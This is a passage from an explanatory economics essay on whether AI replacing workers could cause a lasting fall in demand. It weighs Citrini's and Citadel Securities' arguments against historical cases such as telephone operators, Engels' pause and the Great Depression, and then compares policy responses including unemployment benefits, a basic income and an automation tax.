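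The pattern may be specific to the United States. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied 71 recessions in 17 countries and found that industries with many routine tasks had not regained jobs more slowly in recent decades. They concluded that technology wasn't causing jobless recoveries in other developed countries.

Even in the United States, a recession may only bring forward automation that would have happened within a few years. That would still matter, because the sequencing argument is about speed. If every three jobs lost to weak sales led firms to automate one more, the very bad case would rise from about 10% to about 12%. That ratio is invented, and none of these studies provides one. For m to be near 1, firms would have to respond far more strongly.

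### Citadel Securities' reply

Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by Frank Flight, is the best-known argument that other forces would limit the fall. Flight first argues that if AI were about to replace large numbers of people, the share of adults who use it at work every day should be rising faster and faster, but in early 2026 it was fairly stable. Job ads for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier.

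He thinks Citrini confuses AI's ability to improve itself with companies' ability to use it. New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining users have less to gain. Reorganizing a company is expensive, and regulators may intervene.

This is a good reason to doubt a two-year timetable, but an S-curve is steep in the middle, and Flight can't know how steep this one will be. His survey data also leave out teams that software has replaced entirely.

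Flight's second brake is the cost of computing power. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take "orders of magnitude" more computing power than companies use now. Rising demand raises its price, and once AI costs more than a person for a task, companies stop replacing people at that task. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, reports that AI has already raised the price of memory chips substantially. Companies seem to respond to the price of computing, according to Edward Conard's *Compute demand falters as token spend slows* (2026).

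With Citrini's numbers, though, the product manager earned $15,000 a month and the AI agent costs $200, so the agent would still be cheaper if computing became 70 times as expensive. Physical shortages are a more convincing limit. If there are only enough chips and power for a million such agents, companies can't replace two million managers at any price. But a shortage only delays the job losses until suppliers catch up.

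Flight's last main argument comes from national accounting. Output always equals total spending, so if output surges, some kind of spending must rise too. Flight is right that this rules out output booming while total demand collapses, and the same objection applies to "Ghost GDP".

But the equation also holds in a depression. If customers buy less, firms produce less, and both sides of the equation fall together. National accounting therefore can't show that demand will be high enough to keep everyone employed.

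Flight concludes that a lasting fall in demand would require faster adoption, almost complete replacement of human labor, no government response, very little new investment and unlimited growth in computing power. Something close to this list does seem necessary for a lasting collapse, but a slump requires less. Fornaro and Wolf's three-point fall in the labor share was enough to cause one when interest rates did not change, and the 2007–2009 recession required no automation.

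Others replied with a less cheerful precedent. Lichtenberg describes the "Engels' pause" in Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, when output per person grew but wages stagnated. Workers waited decades to share in the gains, which supports the claim in the sequencing argument that remedies arrive late. But demand did not collapse in the meantime, so the pause is also evidence that an economy can grow for a long time while wages lag.

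### Would a slump stop the data centers?

In Citrini's scenario, companies keep spending more on AI even as consumers buy less. Weak sales push them to cut costs, so they replace more workers with AI and pay for it out of the wages they save. If they cut their AI budgets instead, as one would expect when sales fall, that should slow the next round of layoffs.

That may be right about the companies that use AI, but building data centers takes far more money. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and were forecast to invest about twice that in 2026. They argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. Several of the firms earn much of their money from advertising and online shopping, which depend on consumers. A deep slump would therefore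 reduce both the cash available for new data centers and the expected return on them.

But existing data centers would keep running, and owners with spare capacity might cut prices, which would make replacing workers even cheaper. So the brake would mostly affect how much AI was available to businesses two or three years later, and would do little to stop layoffs in the first year.

Canceled data centers also mean less work for builders and electricians, so the cutback that slows automation weakens demand too. This effect is fairly small in the United States because most of the equipment comes from abroad. Furman estimates that by the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but that Americans produced only about a quarter of what that spending bought. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that imports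 of AI equipment roughly offset the contribution of investment in computers and software to GDP growth.

Capital Economics, a research firm, likewise expects that a retreat in AI investment would slow US growth without causing a recession, as long as demand for AI services holds up, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). It expects Taiwan and South Korea, which supply much of the equipment, to suffer more. Imports protect the American economy because the lost sales fall on foreign suppliers, so they would not help in a worldwide slump.

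### "No natural brake"

Citrini's phrase is wrong about the size of the fall. No evidence puts m near 1, even when share and house prices fall. Displaced workers still buy food and pay rent, some of the lost wages go to people who spend them, and chip shortages and tight budgets limit how fast companies can automate. Lower wages and interest rates also help, at least until interest rates reach zero.

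Citrini has a better case about how slumps end. It points out that the cause of an ordinary recession eventually corrects itself. Builders who have put up too many houses stop building until the extra ones sell, and then they hire again. But a company that has replaced its accountants with software has no reason to bring them back when sales recover. The fall would still end, but it could leave many people out of work until employers had other work for them.

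## How long new work and cheaper goods take to arrive

People who lose jobs to machines have so far found other work eventually, or their children have, but the wait has varied widely. Within a year or two, workers can move into existing kinds of jobs, digital services can get cheaper, and working hours can fall. New occupations have usually taken a decade or more to employ many people, and British workers may have waited two generations for industrialization to raise their wages much. Unemployment benefits in most American states stop after six months, so only the quickest of these changes can prevent the first fall in spending.

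In *The AI job apocalypse is 'unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history,'* Lichtenberg (2026) reports a very confident version of the optimists' case. David George, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, accuses pessimists of the *lump-of-labor fallacy*, the belief that an economy has only a fixed amount of work to do. His example is the spreadsheet: "We lost ~1M bookkeepers and gained ~1.5M financial analysts." George's firm has invested billions in AI companies, but he is right that the amount of work isn't fixed and that new jobs appeared. However, his totals don't show who got those jobs, or when. An analyst's job that a graduate took in 2005 didn't help a bookkeeper who had lost her job at fifty in 1985.

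### Reinstatement

Acemoglu and Restrepo use *reinstatement* to mean the creation of new tasks for people after machines take over old ones. In an economy with 100 tasks, numbered from oldest to newest, machines might do tasks 1 to 40 and people 41 to 100. If every task earns the same amount, people get 60% of income. Software that takes over tasks 41 to 43 cuts this to 57%, the same three-point fall as in Fornaro and Wolf's example. If firms then drop the three oldest tasks and add tasks 101 to 103, which only people can do, people's share returns to 60%.

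Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, explain why new work might appear without government help. Automation makes workers cheaper and easier to find, so employers gain less from automating further and more from creating new kinds of work. But employers will create that work only if someone is likely to buy what the workers produce.

Some economists think AI will break the pattern. Lichtenberg quotes Anton Korinek, who expects that if the quest for artificial general intelligence succeeds, "labor itself becomes optional for the economy." Machines would then take over task 101 as soon as firms added it. The sequencing argument doesn't depend on this, because it only requires the new tasks to arrive late.

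In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how quickly new tasks replace the demand for labor lost to automation in the United States. Between 1947 and 1987, automation reduced the demand for labor by about 0.48% a year, and new tasks raised it by 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, automation reduced it by 0.70% a year, and new tasks raised it by only 0.35%. Even if automation stopped, new tasks would take about 15 years at the 1987–2017 pace to bring labor's share of income from 57% back to 60%, or about 11 years at the earlier pace.

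The estimated rates of automation and new task creation are probably both too low. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer new tasks from changes in each industry's labor share, so if an industry automates some tasks and adds others at the same time, the two effects partly cancel out.

### How much of today's work is new

Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) measured new work more directly in *New Frontiers*, using the lists of job titles that help US census clerks classify people's answers. When clerks keep seeing a title that isn't on the list, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. "Mental-health counselor" appeared in 1970, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010.

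Roughly 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers. These figures are approximate because the Census Bureau doesn't count people by detailed title. Autor and colleagues assume that if a third of the titles in an occupation are new, a third of its workers hold them.

Spread evenly over 78 years, the 60% shift into new job titles comes to about 0.8% of all jobs a year, or about 1.3 million jobs in today's workforce. If AI eliminated 5% of jobs in two years, about 1.5% of jobs would move into new titles in that time. Many of those would go to people who already had work. For example, an electrician who learns to install solar panels gets a new title without filling an extra job. Most displaced people would therefore have to look for work in occupations that already exist.

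A new activity can also take a long time to become a common job. In the 1900 census, Orville and Wilbur Wright both gave their occupation as "Merchant, bicycle". By 1910 they were inventors of aeroplanes, but the census's list of occupations had no entry for "airplane designer" until 1950.

To see what creates new work, Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents with descriptions of jobs. They classified a patent as *automation* if it resembled the tasks workers do (for example, a mail-sorting machine) and as *augmentation* if it resembled what an occupation provides (for example, a method for strengthening fingernails). New job titles tended to appear in occupations with many augmentation patents. Automation patents reduced employment and did not lead to new titles.

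Since 1980, automation patents seem to have reduced employment more strongly than before, while the employment gains from augmentation patents have not grown. Autor and colleagues caution that their measures aren't precise enough to settle this. But together with Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates, their results suggest that automation has displaced work faster than new work has appeared for several decades.

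This hasn't caused mass unemployment. About 80% of Americans aged 25 to 54 had jobs in both 1990 and 2019. The problem has more often been job quality. Before 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office occupations. Since then it has mostly been in well-paid professions, which usually require a degree, and in low-paid services.

Autor and colleagues also found that fewer new job titles appeared in occupations that lost sales to Chinese imports, even after allowing for changes in employment and technology. If a general loss of customers has the same effect, a slump would delay the new work that is supposed to end it.

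### Telephone operators

In 1920 AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and connecting its calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for women. The company then introduced dial telephones city by city. Feigenbaum and Gross studied about 2,800 cities with populations of up to 100,000, of which 261 had switched to dialing by 1940. After a switch, the number of young operators immediately fell by 50–80%. Operators made up about 2% of employed young, white, American-born women, the group AT&T mostly hired. Because turnover was high, the switch may have eliminated what would have been a first job for as many as 10–15% of the women in some age groups.

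The women who already had these jobs fared badly. Operators over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working ten years later than similar operators in cities that hadn't switched. Operators of all ages who still had jobs had moved into occupations that typically paid about 5% less. A government survey of 78 displaced operators found that 51 had work after a year, 18 of them at the telephone company. But many of the 78 had been unemployed for a time and earned less afterward.

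Women who reached working age after the switch did much better, and their employment rate did not fall. More of them became typists, secretaries and waitresses, which made up for most of the lost operator jobs. Many of the additional secretaries worked in local industries that had never employed secretaries. A doctor, for example, might hire a stenographer to take patient notes.

The employment figures alone can't quite rule out that none of the lost operator jobs were replaced, though the growth in other occupations makes that unlikely. The lost jobs were equal in number to 0.66% of the young women in the group. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the group's employment rate rose by 0.03 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way, so a fall of 0.66 points is within the range.

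The new jobs probably appeared because other employers had already wanted to hire young women and now could. Cheaper telephone service doesn't explain them, since telephone companies typically raised their rates when they switched to dialing, and dialing saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone.

Each city switched to dialing suddenly, but the change spread slowly across the country. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) reports that inventors developed the technology in the 1880s, AT&T began using it in the late 1910s, and the whole process took nearly a century. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, ten miles away, didn't switch until 1939. Between 1920 and 1940, dialing probably eliminated about 0.3% of the country's nonfarm jobs, far too few to reduce total demand noticeably.

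In cities where the early years of the Great Depression were worst, however, employment did fall after a switch, and it fell more where the local slump was deeper. So new work replaced the old quickly only where employers had enough customers. This is some of the best evidence for the sequencing argument, because it suggests that the market is worst at replacing lost work during a slump.

### Engels' pause

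In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) described a much longer wait. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46%, while real wages rose by only 12%. Real wages barely rose between 1800 and 1830, so someone who started work as a teenager in 1800 could reach middle age before the average wage rose much. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% compared with 90%.

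In Allen's account, new machines made capital more valuable, and the rate of profit roughly doubled to over 20%. Owners invested much of the profit in more machines and buildings, but they took decades to build enough for the new technology. After that, wages rose along with output.

Demand in Britain didn't collapse, because the income that workers missed out on paid for investment. The country had too little saving to build factories quickly, which is, if anything, the opposite of the problem in the sequencing argument. If owners had spent more on consumption, workers might have waited even longer to benefit.

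Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes much of this. Using newer data, he found a smaller gap between output and wages. He also reported two more optimistic wage estimates, one by Gregory Clark and one from *Unreal Wages?* by Humphries and Weisdorf (2019). Humphries and Weisdorf argue that older figures for annual income are unreliable because they are calculated from daily wages, and nobody knows how many days people worked. They used the pay of workers hired by the year instead.

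| Britain, 1780–1840 | Increase |
|---|---:|
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, Crafts | 38% |
| Real wages, figure Allen quotes | 12% |
| Real wages, with Allen's own price index | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5% |

If Clark is right, there was no pause. Neither Allen nor Crafts finds his wage figures convincing, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer Humphries and Weisdorf's. Charles Feinstein, whose wage data Allen and Crafts both use, also allowed for unemployment, family size and the costs of city life. He found that the living standard of an average working-class family rose by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s, according to Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*.

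Crafts's most interesting objection is that workers judge a wage by how much food and housing it buys, while mill owners compare it with the price of cloth. Cloth and other manufactured exports became cheaper much faster than the things workers' families bought. Measured against the prices of everything Britain produced, wages kept up with output per worker after 1800, even though living standards lagged. Crafts therefore finds that labor's share of income rose slightly, from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, while Allen's figures show it falling to 44%. Profits did take a larger share, but Crafts thinks the increase came out of landowners' share. He also points out that the population was growing about three times as fast as before, which in earlier centuries would have pushed wages down.

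On either account, the technology of the time took half a century or more to improve most workers' lives much.

### Farms and the Great Depression

The 1930s fit the sequencing argument better, because total demand collapsed after decades of farm mechanization. *Sectoral Imbalances and Long Run Crises* (2012), by Delli Gatti, Gallegati and colleagues including the Nobel-winning economist Joseph Stiglitz, argues that the mechanization and the collapse were connected.

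Their argument starts from the fact that people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper. Suppose farmers grow 10% more wheat and have to cut the price by 25% to sell it all. Their revenue falls by 17.5%. If farmers can easily move to factory jobs, some leave, and everyone can end up better off. But moving is expensive, and farmers whose incomes and land values have fallen can't afford it. They stay, earn less and buy fewer manufactured goods. If factory wages don't fall, factories lay people off, so there are no factory jobs for farmers to move to.

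In an article that the economist Arnold Kling quotes, Stiglitz says more than a fifth of Americans worked on farms when the Depression began, and their incomes fell by a third to two-thirds from 1929 to 1932.

But a city family that pays less for bread can spend the difference on something else, so total demand falls only if the farmers would have spent more of that money. Debt probably made a fall in demand more likely. Farmers' loan payments stayed the same when wheat prices fell, so many defaulted, and thousands of rural banks failed during the 1920s.

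The decline of farming may help explain why the Depression was deep and long, but it's a poor explanation of how it started. Farm productivity had been improving for decades and didn't jump in 1929. Farm prices fell so far after that partly because people in the cities had lost their jobs and the banking system was failing.

The move out of farming took most of a century. According to the US Department of Agriculture, farming employed 41% of the workforce in 1900, 21% in 1930 and 4% in 1970. Between 1900 and 1930 its share fell by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year. If AI eliminated 5% of jobs in two years, the change would be almost four times as fast. During the worst years of the Depression the movement reversed, as people without work in the cities went back to family farms. War production then brought strong demand and a large employer, and the farm population fell from about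 30 million in 1940 to about 24 million in 1945, a larger drop than in the previous ten years.

Delli Gatti and colleagues thought manufacturing played the same role in the slump after the 2008 financial crisis that farming had played in the Great Depression. They correctly expected full employment to take years. But unemployment fell from about 8% in 2012 to 3.5% in late 2019, even though manufacturing still employed fewer people than in 2007. Workers may have been trapped for a while, but the economy eventually recovered without a program on the scale of a world war.

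### Cheaper goods

AI itself is getting cheaper much faster than cloth or wheat ever did. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the price of using a model that matched GPT-3.5 on a standard test fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. (GPT-3.5 was the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and a token is a piece of text about as long as a short word.)

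But AI doesn't produce most of what households buy. In the government's Consumer Expenditure Survey for 2023, housing and utilities took about 33% of the average American household's spending, transportation 17%, food 13% and health care 8%. If everything outside that 71% became free, living costs would fall by 29%, and someone who had replaced 60% of their lost pay still couldn't afford their old way of life.

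AI can lower the cost of the other 71% too, by doing a hospital's paperwork or an architect's drawings. If it cut the price of housing, transportation, food and health care by a tenth and the price of everything else by half, living costs would fall by about 22%. That would be a large gain for people who kept their jobs, but it would make up for only part of the income lost by most people who didn't.

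Some costs wouldn't fall even if labor were free. Imas points out that firms would still need land, energy, raw materials and computing power, all of which are scarce. A house in San Francisco is expensive mainly because of its location, and better software can't add land there. Data centers also compete with households for electricity. Since 2000, the price of a television of a given quality has fallen by more than 90% in the United States, while hospital prices have roughly tripled.

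Firms don't always pass their savings on to customers; AT&T, for example, did not. Prices should fall faster where many firms compete, and could fall within months for purely digital services. Cheaper housing requires years of construction, and zoning laws may have to change first.

Falling prices can even make a slump worse. During the early 1930s, US prices fell by about 10% a year, so a loan at 5% interest had a real interest rate of about 15%. Suppose a family's mortgage takes 35% of its income, and then both prices and its pay fall by 20%. Its pay buys as much food as before, but the mortgage now takes 44% of its income. This happens when wages and most prices fall together, so cheaper software alone wouldn't cause it. Lower prices support demand best when they come from lower production costs and people's dollar incomes hold up.

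### Work that people want from people

Some buyers will want a person to do the work even if a machine could. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, but audiences still prefer to watch people play. Many of the job titles in Autor and colleagues' data have no obvious connection to technology. The census added "tattooer" in 1950, "hypnotherapist" in 1980 and "drama therapist" in 2018, apparently because tastes changed and people had more money to spend.

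Jobs like these can be slow to absorb large numbers of people. A few chess players earn a good living, but most earn almost nothing. A drama therapist needs years of training and clients who can pay. If millions of office workers lose their salaries, they will probably cut back on therapy and wine advice before groceries.

Care work is much larger and easier to enter. The United States had about 4 million home health and personal care aides in 2023, and federal rules require only 75 hours of training for many home health aides. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected about 820,000 more of these jobs within ten years, mainly because the population is aging. That is only about a tenth of the roughly 8 million jobs that would disappear if AI eliminated 5% of US jobs.

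Many old people get less care than they need because there isn't enough money to pay for it. The median aide earned about $33,500 in 2023, less than a fifth of what Citrini's fictional product manager had made. Private customers can't easily pay much more, and public programs already fund much of the work. Care could employ many more people within a year or two if public funding rose, but otherwise it would grow slowly and replace only a small part of an office worker's pay.

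### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

People could also work less. In his 1930 essay, Keynes imagined that within a century a fifteen-hour week would be enough. US output per person has risen roughly sevenfold since then, which is within the range he expected. But the forty-hour week, which became the American legal standard in 1940, is still the standard.

People mostly used their higher productivity to buy more, a possibility Keynes had seen. He distinguished needs that people have regardless of what others own from the desire to feel superior, which he thought might never be satisfied. Higher pay also makes free time more expensive, because each hour off means giving up more income.

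Countries have made different choices about working hours. According to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the average German worker worked about 1,340 hours in 2023 and the average American about 1,800. Longer vacations and more part-time work explain much of the difference. Americans have taken more of their free time in retirement. More than half of American men over 65 worked in 1930, compared with about a quarter now. That change took decades and depended on pensions.

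Working hours can fall quickly when employers have too little work. American factory workers averaged 44 hours a week in 1929 and under 35 in 1934, as employers and the government tried to spread the remaining jobs. If AI did 5% of the work, everyone could work 38 hours a week instead of 40, and nobody would have to lose a job. But unless hourly pay rose, total wages would fall as much as with layoffs. The advantage over layoffs is that a family can usually keep up its mortgage payments after a 5% pay cut, and people who aren't afraid of losing their jobs have less reason to save.

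Automation doesn't reduce everyone's work equally. If software takes over half of accounting, a plumber can't give two hours of his week to an accountant. The accountants would have to share the remaining work at half their old pay, or learn a different job.

Keynes worried about life without much work, even for people who could afford it. He thought "with dread" about ordinary people having to give up, within a few decades, habits formed over countless generations. When the textile mill closed in the Austrian village of Marienthal around the same time, the researchers Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied how the villagers used their free time. The villagers read less, and borrowing from the village library fell by about half even though it had stopped charging.

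These villagers were also poor and anxious, so we can learn little from them about leisure with a secure income. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in *Changing Identity* (2014) that long-unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, even though neither their incomes nor their days changed much. Part of the misery of unemployment seems to come from feeling that one ought to be working. That feeling could fade if many people lived without jobs, though this would probably take longer than a recession.

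People can live well without a job and still buy less. If a father loses his job and takes his daughter out of a day care center that cost $1,200 a month, they may both enjoy the extra time together, but the center loses a customer. To keep spending as much as they did when they earned wages, people without jobs need income from somewhere else.

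## How quickly governments can replace lost pay

In the spring of 2020, the United States government more than replaced the pay workers were losing, and the first money arrived about a month after the layoffs began. So a rich country can act fast enough to prevent the fall in household income that the sequencing argument predicts. It is much less certain that it would do the same for AI, because job losses would probably build up more slowly, people would argue about their cause, and many of the jobs might never come back.

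### The spring of 2020

President Trump declared a national emergency over COVID-19 on March 13, 2020. In the week ending March 21, about 3.3 million people filed new claims for unemployment benefits, almost five times the previous record. On March 27 Trump signed the CARES Act, a relief law worth about $2 trillion. It gave most adults $1,200, and the first payments reached bank accounts around April 11. The law also added $600 a week to unemployment benefits until the end of July. Congress chose that amount to bring the average benefit up to the average wage, according to Chicago Booth's *CARES Unemployment Payments Replaced Lost Wages, and Then Some*.

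The table shows the first official estimates. The income and spending figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and Outlays* (2020).

| 2020 | Unemployment rate | Disposable income, change from previous month | Consumer spending, change from previous month |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| March | 4.4% | −2.0% | −7.5% |
| April | 14.7% | +12.9% | −13.6% |
| May | 13.3% | −4.9% | +8.2% |

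US unemployment more than tripled in April 2020, but household income rose. The Bureau of Economic Analysis reported that government benefits more than offset the declines in most other kinds of income. Income fell in May, after most of the one-time payments had gone out, but it was still about 5% higher than in February, while spending was almost 14% lower than in February.

People cut back because many shops and restaurants were closed and they were afraid of catching the virus, not because they lacked income. Households saved 33% of their disposable income in April, according to *April Personal Income Spending* (2020). The episode shows that mass unemployment need not reduce household income, but it is a poor test of whether replacing income keeps businesses busy. Comparing households gives better evidence. Low-income families lost the most pay, but their spending recovered fastest once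 the payments began, according to research cited in *US Unemployment Insurance Replacement Rates During the Pandemic* (Ganong, Noel and Vavra, 2020).

### Why most unemployed people got a raise

Ganong and colleagues calculated that 76% of workers eligible for regular unemployment benefits could collect more than they had earned. The median worker could collect 145% of their lost pay, or 134% after accounting for taxes and employer benefits such as health insurance.

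This happened because Congress added the same $600 for everyone. People who lost their jobs had earned an average of $886 a week, but the median was only $630, so the supplement was large compared with most people's pay. Nevada, whose benefits are close to the middle of the national range, normally pays 52% of a worker's earnings up to a maximum of $469 a week:

| Weekly pay before the layoff | Normal benefit | Share of pay | Benefit with the extra $600 | Share of pay |
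|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $630 | $328 | 52% | $928 | 147% |
| $902 | $469 | 52% | $1,069 | 119% |
| $3,460 | $469 | 14% | $1,069 | 31% |

The last row roughly matches Citrini's fictional product manager, who earned $180,000 a year. The most generous unemployment program in American history would have replaced less than a third of her pay. To protect office workers' spending as well as it protected waiters', Congress would have to raise the caps or tie the supplement to each person's earnings. It used a flat amount in 2020 partly because officials thought they couldn't calculate individual amounts in time. Governments could fix that problem in advance by upgrading the computers that calculate benefits.

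Early studies found no sign that paying people more than their old wages reduced total employment, though it might be expected to stop them from looking for work. This may be because there were few jobs to take and everyone knew the supplement would soon end. Neither reason would apply to a generous benefit that lasted for years.

### Why slow losses are harder

In March 2020, politicians had an unusually easy case for replacing lost pay. Millions of people lost their jobs within weeks, everyone knew why, and nobody could blame the unemployed. Most people also expected the jobs to return, so the help looked temporary.

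That agreement didn't last. The $600 supplement expired in July with unemployment still above 10%. Trump offered a smaller temporary payment by memorandum in August. Congress had acted in two weeks when the emergency felt more urgent, but this time it took five months. The new supplement, passed in late December, was only $300 a week.

Job losses from AI could at first look like that autumn, because employers are mostly hiring less and economists still disagree about the cause. New graduates usually get no unemployment benefits, and most other people's benefits stop after six months.

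Trade Adjustment Assistance, a former US program for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition, paid for retraining and extended their income support while they trained. But workers had to apply as a group and show that trade had contributed to their layoffs, and many never applied. Congress let the program lapse in July 2022. Deciding who qualified for a similar program for people who lost their jobs to AI would be even harder, since few companies could say which of their layoffs AI had caused.

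The federal government could also borrow easily in 2020. Its deficit reached $3.1 trillion, about 15% of national output, and it could borrow for ten years at less than 1% interest. Inflation later peaked at 9.1%, and economists still argue about how much of it the relief payments caused. With prices rising by nearly 4% a year in late 2026, borrowing on that scale again would risk making inflation worse.

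### Help that needs no new law

Governments offset some lost pay without passing new laws. When people lose their jobs, they pay less tax and claim benefits, so their disposable income falls by less than their pay. Economists call these effects *automatic stabilizers*.

Suppose a worker earns $5,000 a month, pays $1,000 in tax and would get $1,600 a month in unemployment benefits. If she is laid off, she loses $5,000 of monthly pay, but her disposable income falls by only $2,400, from $4,000 to $1,600. The automatic stabilizers, here her benefits and the tax she no longer owes, absorb 52% of the loss. When her benefits run out, only the $1,000 tax saving remains, and the stabilizers absorb 20%.

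The economists Mathias Dolls, Clemens Fuest and Andreas Peichl estimated that, across the whole population, taxes and benefits would absorb about 34% of the income lost to a rise in unemployment in the United States, and 47% in the European Union. A European economy should therefore be able to withstand a longer delay before its parliament acts.

The US also has a permanent program that adds 13 weeks or more of benefits in states with high unemployment, but it suits an ordinary recession much better than lasting displacement. Under its standard rule, unemployment among insured workers must be at least 20% higher than its average over the previous two years. If unemployment jumps and then stays high, that average rises until the state no longer qualifies, and the extra weeks end while people are still out of work. This was about to happen in many states after the 2007–2009 recession, so Congress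 temporarily changed the rule.

The economist Claudia Sahm has proposed automatic payments to households in recessions. They would start when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. This would work well if layoffs came suddenly. But if unemployment rose by 0.4 points every year, the payments would never start, even though unemployment would be two points higher after five years. A second trigger, based on the number of people out of work for more than six months or the share of adults with jobs, would help the policy respond to job losses from AI.

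### Larger benefits or a basic income

A *universal basic income*, or UBI, is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Once the payment system existed, nobody would have to prove that AI took their job. A UBI would also reach graduates, freelancers and people who had moved to lower-paid work.

Paying every adult is an expensive way to replace lost pay. Suppose AI eliminates 5% of American jobs, or about 8 million, and the people who lose them earned an average of $70,000 a year. Replacing 60% of their pay would cost about $340 billion a year, or roughly 1% of national output. Paying every adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, almost ten times as much, and someone who had lost a $70,000 salary would get only $12,000 a year.

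If a slump begins within the next few years, longer and higher unemployment benefits therefore look like the better first response. States already know how to pay them, and the money goes to people who have just lost income. A basic income makes more sense if displacement becomes so widespread that most people without work are unlikely to find another job.

### Policies that change how much firms automate

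Benefits help people after they lose their jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas ask which policies would stop firms from automating too much to begin with. In their model, each firm ignores how its layoffs reduce other firms' sales. In the earlier example with seven firms, each automates 65% of its tasks, although together they would earn the most if each automated 35%.

| Policy | Share firms automate | Share that maximizes joint profit | Gap, in points |
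|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Basic income | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Workers get half of all profits | 64% | 35% | 29 |
| Workers get all profits | 61% | 35% | 26 |
| Retraining that doubles the pay people recover, to 60% | 67% | 50% | 17 |
| Tax of 0.30 per automated task | 35% | 35% | 0 |

A basic income brings in more customers but doesn't change what a firm saves by automating one more task, so the firm makes the same choice about whether to automate it. A tax on profits doesn't change that choice either. If automating a task would add $10 to profit before tax, it adds $6 after a 40% tax, so the firm still gains by automating.

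Giving workers shares in their companies helps only a little. Workers spend part of their share of the profits on the firms' products, so a firm that automates loses slightly more in sales, but most of the loss still falls on its competitors. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also find that no firm would share its profits voluntarily.

Retraining narrows the gap by helping displaced workers find better-paid work. Firms automate slightly more than before, but automation does less harm.

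Of the policies in the table, only a tax on each automated task closes the gap completely. The right rate is

tax per automated task = ℓ × (1 − 1/N)

where ℓ is the spending lost when a task is automated and N is the number of firms. In the example ℓ is 0.35, measured in units of the wage. Each firm already bears a seventh of that loss through its own sales, so the tax charges it for the other six-sevenths, or 0.30.

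The government could use the revenue to pay displaced workers. As they recovered more of their pay, the loss in spending would shrink, and so would the tax given by the formula. In the example, if all of the revenue went to the displaced workers, the tax would settle at 0.21 and they would recover 51% of their pay instead of 30%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that such a tax could be temporary. They cite research by João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, who found that the best tax on robots falls to zero once the workers who chose their occupations before the robots came have retired.

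### What the ranking leaves out

This ranking is based only on whether a policy corrects one mistake, each firm's failure to count the sales other firms lose when it automates, so it is little help in judging which policy best prevents a slump. In the example, a basic income worth about 46% of the wage would restore all the lost sales, even though firms would still automate 65% of their tasks. The paper calls a basic income a complement to the tax. It also warns that higher profits could attract new competitors, which would increase automation, though in this example by at most five percentage points.

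An automation tax would also be hard to introduce quickly, because someone has to decide what counts as an automated task. If an accounting firm grows from 100 clients to 200 without hiring anyone, has it automated a hundred clients' worth of work? Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think tax officials could judge this from payroll records and companies' purchases of AI. They acknowledge that firms might move the work abroad if only one country had the tax, so that country might need a matching charge on imports.

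*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much more detailed system. Companies would register their AI agents and robots, and a ledger would divide the value of each piece of work among people, AI, robots, data and other capital. One way to measure an AI's share would be to switch it off and see how much worse the result is. Companies would pay less if their AI made workers more productive or created new kinds of jobs. That distinction is sensible, but applying it to millions of tasks would take years of preparation and invite many disputes. The system has not yet been tested.

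Severance pay looks better than the ranking suggests. If the government in the seven-firm example required firms to pay each displaced worker 32% of the pay for the job, firms would automate about 35% of their tasks, the same share as under the tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas still count a gap, because severance is also a cost to firms acting together, and they would automate even less. But the money would go directly to displaced workers on the day they lost their jobs. If the loss lasted three years, the payment would be nearly a year's salary.

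The main problem with severance is that it does nothing for people whom firms never hire, and it can make employers more reluctant to hire. American unemployment insurance has a similar weakness. Layoffs raise the unemployment tax rate a company later pays, which works as a very mild tax on displacement, but a company that shrinks by not replacing people who leave avoids the increase.

### Making workers cheaper to employ

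Fornaro and Wolf recommend that the government pay part of firms' wage costs, or cut taxes on labor, which has the same effect. They assume that owners pay for the subsidy through a tax that doesn't depend on what the owners do. If s is the share of wages that the government covers, workers' share of income becomes

workers' share = share of tasks people do ÷ (1 − s)

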